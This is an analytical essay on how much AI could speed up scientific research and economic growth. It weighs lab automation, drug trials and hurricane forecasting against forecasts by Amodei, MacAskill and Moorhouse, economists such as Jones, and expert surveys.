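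These estimates measure how much research a field could do, not how soon any one project would finish. A biologist may spend an hour preparing cells and then wait three weeks for them to grow. The model counts only labor, so it includes the hour but not the three weeks. More people could prepare more cells in parallel, so a field could produce four times as many results a year while each chain of dependent experiments took nearly as long as before.

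### Robots that work all night

Automated laboratories reduce the part of the delay that comes from people working by hand and needing sleep. In 2020 chemists at the University of Liverpool described a robot that moved around an ordinary laboratory, weighing chemicals and operating the instruments. It worked more than 21 hours a day and carried out 688 experiments in eight days, in batches of 16, with software choosing each batch based on earlier results. It found a mixture six times as good as the starting one at producing hydrogen from water, a search that would have taken a person months.

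The search still took 43 batches in a row, but each was quick. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a search that ran more than 36,000 reactions in only six rounds. GPT-5 designed the experiments for an automated laboratory, and the system cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40%. With enough equipment, a laboratory can run a few very large rounds instead of many small ones.

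Speed is of limited use if nobody can interpret the results reliably. In 2023, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robots had made 41 new materials in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Other chemists reanalyzed the data and concluded that none of the materials was new and that the software had mistaken known, disordered compounds for new, ordered ones. The robots did the mixing and heating very fast, but people needed several more months to determine what the robots had made.

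Robots can also do only some kinds of experiment. James Zou, who builds AI systems for research at Stanford University, told Hall that automation works mostly for some chemistry experiments and becomes much harder with animals. Automation is also expensive.

Such robots can't do most of the work of developing an AI-designed drug. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal lung disease, and to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks that protein. The company went from choosing the target to having a candidate drug in about 18 months, a process that often takes three years or more. The main human trials began in early 2022, and in June 2025 *Nature Medicine* published the results of a trial with 71 patients. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 milliliters more than before, while those on the placebo could breathe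 out 20 milliliters less.

That was an encouraging result from a small group, and regulators will want a larger trial. The two rounds of testing took more than three years, twice as long as the discovery work, although patients in the second trial took the drug for only 12 weeks. Most of the remaining time must have gone into preparing the trials, recruiting patients and analyzing data. A better-run system could cut much of that time even if patients' lungs responded no faster to the drug.

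AI might save more time by picking drugs that work. Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 80% to 90% of drugs discovered with AI passed the first phase of trials, well above the usual rate. About 40% passed the second phase, the first to test whether a drug helps patients, which is roughly the industry average. Only ten drugs had got that far, so the second figure could easily change. But the difference between the two phases fits the idea that AI has so far become better at designing safe molecules than at knowing which target matters in a disease.

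### An extra day of warning

Hurricane forecasting shows how much a better model can do with existing observations. Nobody can run experiments on hurricanes, and a faster computer can't make next year's storms arrive sooner. But forecasters have decades of records, and they can train a new model on past storms.

In August 2026 *Nature* published a study of Google DeepMind's hurricane model. The model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). Weather forecasts in general have improved by about a day per decade, so an extra day is a large gain. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), hurricane specialist Michael Lowry found that in the 2026 season up to September 6, the model also beat the US National Hurricane Center's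 official forecasts of storms' paths by up to 30% at five days.

The extra day came mainly from better use of the data. This is direct evidence that, at least in this field, people had not already learned everything they could from their observations. Small errors in measuring today's weather still grow until they ruin the forecast, which probably rules out detailed forecasts much beyond two weeks. A better model brings forecasters closer to that limit but doesn't extend it much.

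AI can also search for better instruments. The physicist Mario Krenn designs experiments with software that tries arrangements of lasers, mirrors and detectors people might never consider. In Quanta Magazine's *What happens when AI starts to ask the questions* (2025), he imagines that somewhere in the space of all possible physics experiments "there's a fantastic new microscope or gravitational wave detector". If he is right, physicists have missed good designs. Someone would still have to build the detector, and the existing US detectors took two decades, including a major upgrade, to get from the start of construction to the first detection.

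### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known estimate of what all this means for biology comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a former biophysicist. In 2024 Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners and work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. He asked what would hold them back, and listed five things:

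- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals and hardware take time, and experiments often have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and the need for consent.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

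Amodei expects the first four to loosen over time. Intelligent systems could develop ways to replace experiments on live animals with experiments on cells in a dish, or help build the accelerator that provides the missing data. So he expects progress to be slow at first compared with the speed of thought, then to pick up as AI systems find ways around each obstacle.

His estimate for biology rests on the claim that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as gene editing or a better microscope, drives more than half of all progress in the field. He argues that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many came years later than they could have, often from small projects that few people believed in. Most don't depend on one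 another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

He concludes from this that AI could "at least 10x the rate of these discoveries" (quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering) and fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. This depends heavily on the discoveries being independent. If each one had to follow the one before, a tenfold speedup would be possible only if waiting took up less than a tenth of the original time, however fast the thinking. With many separate chains of discoveries, ten times as many can run side by side at their ordinary pace.

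One of his examples looks more like a chain of discoveries than he suggests. He writes that people had known of CRISPR, a bacterial defense against viruses, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. In 1987 scientists had seen only a strange repeated pattern in bacterial DNA. In 2005 they noticed that pieces of it matched viruses, in 2007 they showed that it protected bacteria, and in 2012 they showed how to aim its cutting enzyme at a chosen sequence. Each discovery made the next much easier to think of. Bacteria grow overnight, so scientists can have spent little of the 25 years waiting for experiments. A faster and more attentive mind might have gone through these steps in a year or two, which is almost exactly what Yudkowsky's question to Chollet suggested.

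In a passage that Lockwood quotes, Amodei says an even bigger speedup might be possible, with 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but he is "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year". Both would require at least 100 times the normal pace, so his doubt must be about reaching such a pace immediately, before anyone has built the faster tools.

Some readers of *Machines of Loving Grace* have criticized the estimate as too low. In an online discussion, one objected that Amodei treats AI as only slightly smarter than the best people for the whole 5 to 10 years, without arguing that it would stop improving there. The same reader doubted that anyone could be confident that most of Amodei's bottlenecks were unavoidable. Another thought that humanlike robots alone could run experiments at least ten times as fast as people do by hand. That would be true of experiments that consist mostly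 of handling things, but not of one that consists mostly of waiting for a tumor to grow, unless somebody finds a different experiment.

Other people think the estimate is far too high. The economist Daron Acemoglu left AI's effects on science out of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within ten years. The mathematical results of 2026 make that view hard to defend for science as a whole. In the laboratory sciences, the evidence so far is closer to Acemoglu's expectation than to Amodei's. AI saves hours of work each week, but there has been no visible jump in new treatments. But Amodei's forecast starts only when AI can do all of a biologist's desk work and direct the laboratory work too, so surveys of people using AI as an assistant can't test it.

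### How much of the waiting is necessary

The pandemic gives a rough idea of how much delay people can remove when they try. Before 2020 the fastest new vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years, and a decade or more was common. Moderna needed 11 months for the same kinds of trial. Most of the usual decade must therefore go on raising money, waiting to see whether one stage succeeds before paying for the next, finding volunteers, and queuing for decisions, rather than on biology. The comparison overstates how much time could usually be saved, since governments paid most of the costs and infections were common.

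Regulation accounts for less of the 11 months than people might expect. US regulators took 18 days to decide on Moderna's application, while an ordinary review of a new drug takes about ten months. They also required about two months of follow-up after the second injection for at least half of the volunteers. This caused some delay but also provided safety information, because most serious side effects of vaccines appear within six weeks.

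Regulators could have saved much more time by accepting weaker evidence. On May 18, seven months before the authorization, Moderna announced that its first volunteers had produced antibodies. Approving the vaccine then would have meant giving it to millions of people without knowing whether it prevented disease. Researchers could also have avoided the wait for natural infections by infecting vaccinated volunteers on purpose. British scientists began deliberately infecting volunteers in 2021, but only after months of preparing the virus and getting ethical approval. Whether such a trial is acceptable depends on how much risk people may take for others, and a faster intelligence would have no special authority to decide that.

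A better mind could avoid some of the waiting by designing better experiments. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 chemicals kills a certain bacterium, and that each test takes a week. Testing them one at a time could take 999 weeks, or about 19 years. Testing half of them together, then half of the remaining candidates, and so on takes ten weeks. But a researcher can also finish in one week by running ten tests at the same time. They label the chemicals with ten-digit binary numbers, and put into the first test every chemical whose first digit is 1, into the second every chemical whose second digit is 1, and so on. The tests in which the bacterium dies show which digits of the right chemical's number are 1. Real chemicals interfere with one another, and there may be several good ones or none, so the saving is rarely this large.

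The choice of what to test matters as much. Suppose a laboratory scores 100 possible drugs with a disease model, such as cells in a dish, and takes the best one into trials. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the drugs' real value to patients, and both are normally distributed, the chosen drug will on average be about 1.25 standard deviations better than a typical one. Scoring 1,000 drugs raises that to 1.62, but so does keeping the original 100 and improving the correlation to 0.65. Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley made this argument about the drug industry in 2016, and found that small improvements in how well a model predicts results in patients can be worth more than testing ten times as many compounds. A drug that works much better also needs a smaller trial, since doubling the effect cuts the number of patients needed to about a quarter.

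Simulation could in principle replace experiments altogether, as it does for Go. Engineers already skip many physical tests of aircraft and chips because they know the relevant physics well. Nobody can simulate a human body that well, because too little is known about how its parts interact, and the missing facts have to come from measurements. Even a very good simulation might miss rare events. The mRNA vaccines occasionally cause inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men, and doctors recognized this only in 2021, after millions of people had received them.

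Doctors often shorten trials by measuring something that changes sooner than the outcome they care about. In the 1990s regulators approved new HIV drugs based on how much virus remained in patients' blood after a few months, which saved years of counting deaths. The same approach failed with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Doctors prescribed them widely because they suppressed the extra beats that often precede cardiac arrest, until a trial in 1989 found that patients taking two of the drugs died more often than those on a placebo. A better mind might have suspected the danger from what people already knew about the heart, but somebody still had to give the drugs to patients and wait to be sure.

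## Estimates of how much faster technology as a whole could move

Faster thinking has helped mathematics a great deal but has so far done little for drug trials. An estimate for technology as a whole has to combine fields like these, and the result depends heavily on how one combines them. People who assume similar AI systems can differ more than tenfold in their estimates of the pace of progress.

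### Three hundred years in ten

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They illustrate the pace by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a single decade starting in 1925. On that timeline, people first walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

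Their calculation uses Jones's research equation, in which λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. They follow Bloom and colleagues, who assumed that λ is 0.75 and, on that assumption, estimated that β was 2.4 for the economy between 1930 and 2015. Research effort grew by about 4% a year in that period, so the equation implies that technology improved by (0.75/2.4) × 4%, or 1.25% a year. "Technology" here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and equipment. At that rate, it rises about 3.5-fold in a century.

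MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how far technology could advance in the decade after AI systems come to contribute as much to research as people do. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing, but algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year and the computing power for running AI doubles each year. Research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. They find that productivity ends up about 50 times as high, which they equate with more than 300 years of progress at the present pace.

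It is fairly easy to check this. If A is the level of technology after ten years, compared with the start, the equation gives

A^2.4 = 1 + 0.03 × (5^7.5 − 1)/1.207 ≈ 4,340

The 0.03 is β times the starting growth rate, 5^7.5 is the increase in research effort raised to the power λ, and 1.207 is the yearly growth rate of that term (0.75 × ln 5). So A is about 33, which corresponds to 280 years. Calculating year by year, using the research effort reached at the end of each year, gives 49, which is probably where the 50 comes from. The difference hardly affects the argument.

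The estimate would also remain large if AI grew more slowly. If algorithms stopped improving and only computing power kept doubling, the decade would still bring about 81 years of progress. The choice of λ matters more. Past growth determines only the ratio of λ to β, as with the fields that had the same history but different exponents. With λ at 1 and β at 3.2, the decade brings 310 years of progress, but with λ at 0.25 and β at 0.8, it brings 86.

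MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a reason to expect a high λ for AI, which is that additional copies of an AI researcher would be as good as the original. With human researchers, Ekerdt and Wu argued in 2024, about half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect comes from a decline in average ability as their number grows, because the most able people go into research first. Copies of an AI researcher could still duplicate one another's work.

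### If research can't use all the extra effort

The calculation assumes that thinking can replace everything else that research needs. The table shows the same equation's results when we change one assumption at a time.

| Change | Technology after ten years | Equivalent progress at the usual pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 times | 280 years |
| Useful effort limited to 1,000 times the starting level | 4.4 times | 119 years |
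| Useful effort limited to 100 times | 2.4 times | 71 years |
| Useful effort limited to 10 times | 1.5 times | 31 years |
| Half of the research inputs stay fixed | 3.6 times | 103 years |
| Each tenfold increase in effort helps by the same amount | 1.6 times | 38 years |

The limits in the second to fourth rows are a simple version of Trammell's ceiling on parallelization. In the row on fixed inputs, thinking and all other inputs, such as laboratories and patients, each have an exponent of one half, and only thinking grows.

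MacAskill and Moorhouse include a version of the last row, at Trammell's suggestion. In their version, ideas don't get harder to find, and ten million times the effort raises productivity growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. They concede that "the case no longer seems clear" on these assumptions, especially if ideas do get harder to find (the fishing-out effect). Including that effect, with β at 2.4, gives the 38 years.

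Technology could therefore still advance by a century in a decade under some fairly severe restrictions, but not under all of them. Even in the worst row with a hard limit, technology moves three times as fast as usual. Nobody has measured where the limit is, so the 280 years are best read as what would happen if there were no limit.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to expect the restrictions to be mild. AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments, and simulations could replace some of them. They also argue that overall progress is an average over fields, so the slowest ones don't hold back the total. Even if medicine and particle physics stood still, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation would still add up to a century's worth. Many economists would dispute this argument about averaging.

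### What is essential and slow

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, starts from the economist William Baumol's observation in the 1960s that when productivity rises quickly in one part of the economy, its products get cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. Farming is the standard example. The slow parts come to dominate the economy, and growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

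Suppose half of an economy improves by 30% a year and the other half by 1%, and people need the products of both. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, then

1/total = 0.5/fast half + 0.5/slow half

This is Amdahl's law again, with output in place of speed.

| After | Fast half | Slow half | Total | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1 | 1 | 1 | 14% |
| 10 years | 13.8 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.7% |
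| 20 years | 190 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.1% |

A simple average of the two halves would have reached 96 after twenty years. MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that progress in one field doesn't have to wait for the others, but its value depends on what people can do with it.

Growth can continue if automation keeps spreading to the slow half. In one case that Aghion and colleagues work through, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, and growth settles at a steady rate.

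In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate how much these "weak links" limit gains in output. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a research equation from the same Charles Jones. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. If machines did all of that work infinitely well, output would rise by only about 2% with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less with the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. If machines did half of all labor infinitely well, which is about a third of the economy, output would rise by 18%. These figures assume a one-time change with everything else held fixed, so they exclude better ideas in the other two thirds of the economy.

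The full model includes ideas, and machines gradually take over tasks in research as well as in production. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have in the economy as a whole, growth rises from 2% a year to just 2.5% by 2075. In another version, the whole economy becomes like the computer industry, where machines have improved much faster. Growth is then close to 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

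The model depends on estimates that Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a measurement they themselves call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the estimated gap between how fast machines and people improve at a task falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. The model's dates depend on these estimates, but the general point about weak links doesn't.

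The history of computing supports the argument. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but "you and I are not 100 million times more productive". Engineers made a very long sequence of advances in chips while the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year. But those chips could do only a narrow range of work. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example that computers invert matrices extremely fast, while people still decide which matrix to invert. AI systems increasingly make such decisions too.

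Research is also limited by the tasks that improve least. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between research tasks and that a third of research spending goes on machines and other non-labor inputs. If the machines became infinitely good at what they already do, research would go 2.25 times as fast. If AI did only half of those machine tasks, with telescopes and centrifuges among the rest, infinitely good AI would make research go 1.44 times as fast.

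Automating more of the researchers' own tasks makes a much bigger difference. With infinitely good machines, automating a quarter of what researchers do gives a fourfold speedup, and automating 90% gives up to 225-fold. But the 225-fold speedup requires equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges to become infinitely good as well. If the equipment doesn't improve, the same formula gives about 18-fold for automating 90%, and only 36-fold for automating every human task. Benjamin Jones therefore recommends making such estimates field by field. Pure mathematics has few tasks other than thinking, so the limit there could be very high.

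### From invention to use

A new technology does nothing for the economy until people use it. This is central to the case that Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish improvements in AI methods from the products companies build with them and from the spread of those products, which they expect to take decades. Factories, for example, took about forty years to get most of the benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. RAND likewise suggests that AI may take time to have its full effect, as earlier transformational technologies did.

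Current figures give this view some support. AI proved several famous conjectures during 2026, but only a quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau survey data that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, and use at work is rising gradually. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies that reported any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%.

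However, counting firms understates how fast AI is being adopted where it matters most for invention, because a restaurant and an AI laboratory each count as one firm. AI laboratories already use AI for nearly all their code. Slow adoption elsewhere delays the next invention only when inventors need something from outside, such as a new factory, customers' money or records of how a product performs.

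EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* applies a similar argument to Amodei's "country of geniuses", predicting that ideas will keep running into barriers when people try to put them into practice. This fits Fort and colleagues' finding that firms still produce plenty of patents for their research spending but grow more slowly. A million AI inventors could make this imbalance worse. They could also work on the barriers, by designing products that are easier to install or handling permit applications, but they couldn't make customers or regulators decide as quickly as the AIs work.

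### Between human-level AI and superintelligence

In June 2026 Google DeepMind published a long report on what might slow AI down after it reaches human level. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, define superintelligence informally as a system more capable than large organizations of people. They list seven possible obstacles, together with what might overcome each:

- **Data:** Developers may run out of good training data, but AI systems can generate more through simulation and practice.
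- **Resources:** Chips, energy and money may not grow fast enough, unless AI earns enough to pay for them or becomes more efficient.
- **Methods:** Today's neural networks may be the wrong approach. Even AI below human level could help people find a better one.
- **Harder research:** Each advance may take more effort, but AI systems can supply the effort and may need fewer experiments.
- **New concepts:** AI trained on human ideas may be unable to form its own, though large groups of such systems could still outperform people.
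- **Evaluation:** Developers need ways to score work that is better than any person's, and nobody yet knows how to do this for intelligence in general.
- **Deliberate slowdown:** Accidents or public opposition may lead governments to limit AI, while international competition pushes the other way.

Genewein and colleagues think that research getting harder may be only a minor obstacle. The 18-fold increase in researchers that kept Moore's law going took decades of training and hiring. A company could start 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work. If effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, keeps growing about tenfold a year as it has recently, the company could run 18 times as many at no extra cost after about fifteen months. They add that these estimates cover only the thinking involved in research, and that AI researchers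 would still have to run experiments and collect data.

The difficulty of forming new concepts is the obstacle that bears most directly on whether advances have to come in order. The report describes a hypothetical modern AI system trained on as much text as today's systems, but with text that contains only the science known before Newton. According to the report, such a system probably couldn't reason its way to general relativity without calculus or electromagnetism. It would probably also have to test new concepts against the physical world, which might slow its progress to the pace of experimental science. The Riemann proof doesn't settle whether AI can form new concepts, because it adapts a method that people had invented for a related problem.

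The report gives no overall estimate of speed and treats the size of each obstacle as an open question, but it calculates what happens if capabilities stall while costs keep falling. If a task costs $1 billion in computing power today and the price falls by three quarters each year, the task will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Lower costs would weaken one cause of slow adoption, although they wouldn't help a firm reorganize its work.

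### What experts expect

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after machines reached a high level of human ability. In 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues published a much larger survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Some of them rated the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. A little over half of this group gave the argument about an even chance or better of being broadly correct. They answered in 2023, when AI could do only a small part of a researcher's work.

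A newer set of interviews, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), defines an intelligence explosion purely by the growth of AI's own capabilities. Someone could expect such an explosion and still doubt that factories or medicines would improve ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion very seriously, write that even AI systems that generally surpass people may not speed up technology much, because experiments, regulation and supply chains for specialized materials take time.

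The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* is more useful here because it covers what would follow if AI became very capable. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the institute and its partners surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, according to a summary reposted on the website beSpacific. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and robots do all the work in autonomous factories. The economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%.

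They then predicted the US economy's growth if it happened. The median economist expected 3.5% a year in 2050, and 2.5% without assuming any particular scenario. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the AI experts expected 5.3%. For comparison, the economy grew by about 4% a year in the boom after the Second World War.

The survey also asked about total factor productivity, which is what MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected it to grow by 2% a year in 2030 and 2.5% in 2050, up from 1% now (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). Progress in 2050 would then be two and a half times as fast as today. The 50-fold increase in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* requires productivity to grow by an average of 48% a year.

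### Why the forecasts are so far apart

Even when told to assume the rapid scenario, economists gave forecasts less than a tenth of MacAskill and Moorhouse's, so most of this disagreement must be about what very capable AI would do rather than how capable AI will become. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap largely to economists' belief in weak links. The scenario leaves some room for other explanations, since AI that surpasses people at most tasks may still leave a few essential ones to them.

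Someone can accept that weak links limit growth and still expect extremely fast growth, if machines replace those links quickly enough. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) finds much of a talk by Charles Jones sensible, but forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones assumes. Jones's fastest case reaches 13% by then, apparently in a later version of the model.

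People also forecast different quantities. Amodei's estimate is about discoveries in biology, and Hanson's is about the size of the economy. A laboratory could invent a century's worth of medicines in a decade while national income hardly changed, because many of the medicines would still be in trials and healthier people don't always produce more. Yudkowsky asked how fast a mind could run through the inventions. National income is a poor measure of that, although it matters for how soon people benefit.

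Both sides extrapolate a long way. MacAskill and Moorhouse use an equation that fits research effort growing by 4% a year to predict what happens when it grows fivefold. The economists rely on growth records from a time when no machine could do most jobs, and the Lucas critique applies to that evidence too. Forecasts add no new observations of how long a step takes. They are useful mainly because forecasters have to commit to a view of how thinking, waiting and adoption combine, and later events can contradict that view.

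The survey answers are somewhat out of date because they came before this year's mathematical proofs and METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Those results are a good reason to put the chance of the rapid scenario above 14%. They are a weaker reason to change the growth forecasts for that scenario, because mathematics and AI research have few of the weak links that worry economists.

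Growth figures could soon rule out some possibilities. In Jones and Tonetti's version where everything improves like computers, the economy is growing by more than 6% a year by 2030, which would be obvious. Their slower version is much harder to test. They ran it with all tasks eventually automated, with 3% of tasks never automated, and with a case in between. Growth eventually explodes in one case and falls to 0.5% a year in another, but the three paths look the same for the next 75 years.
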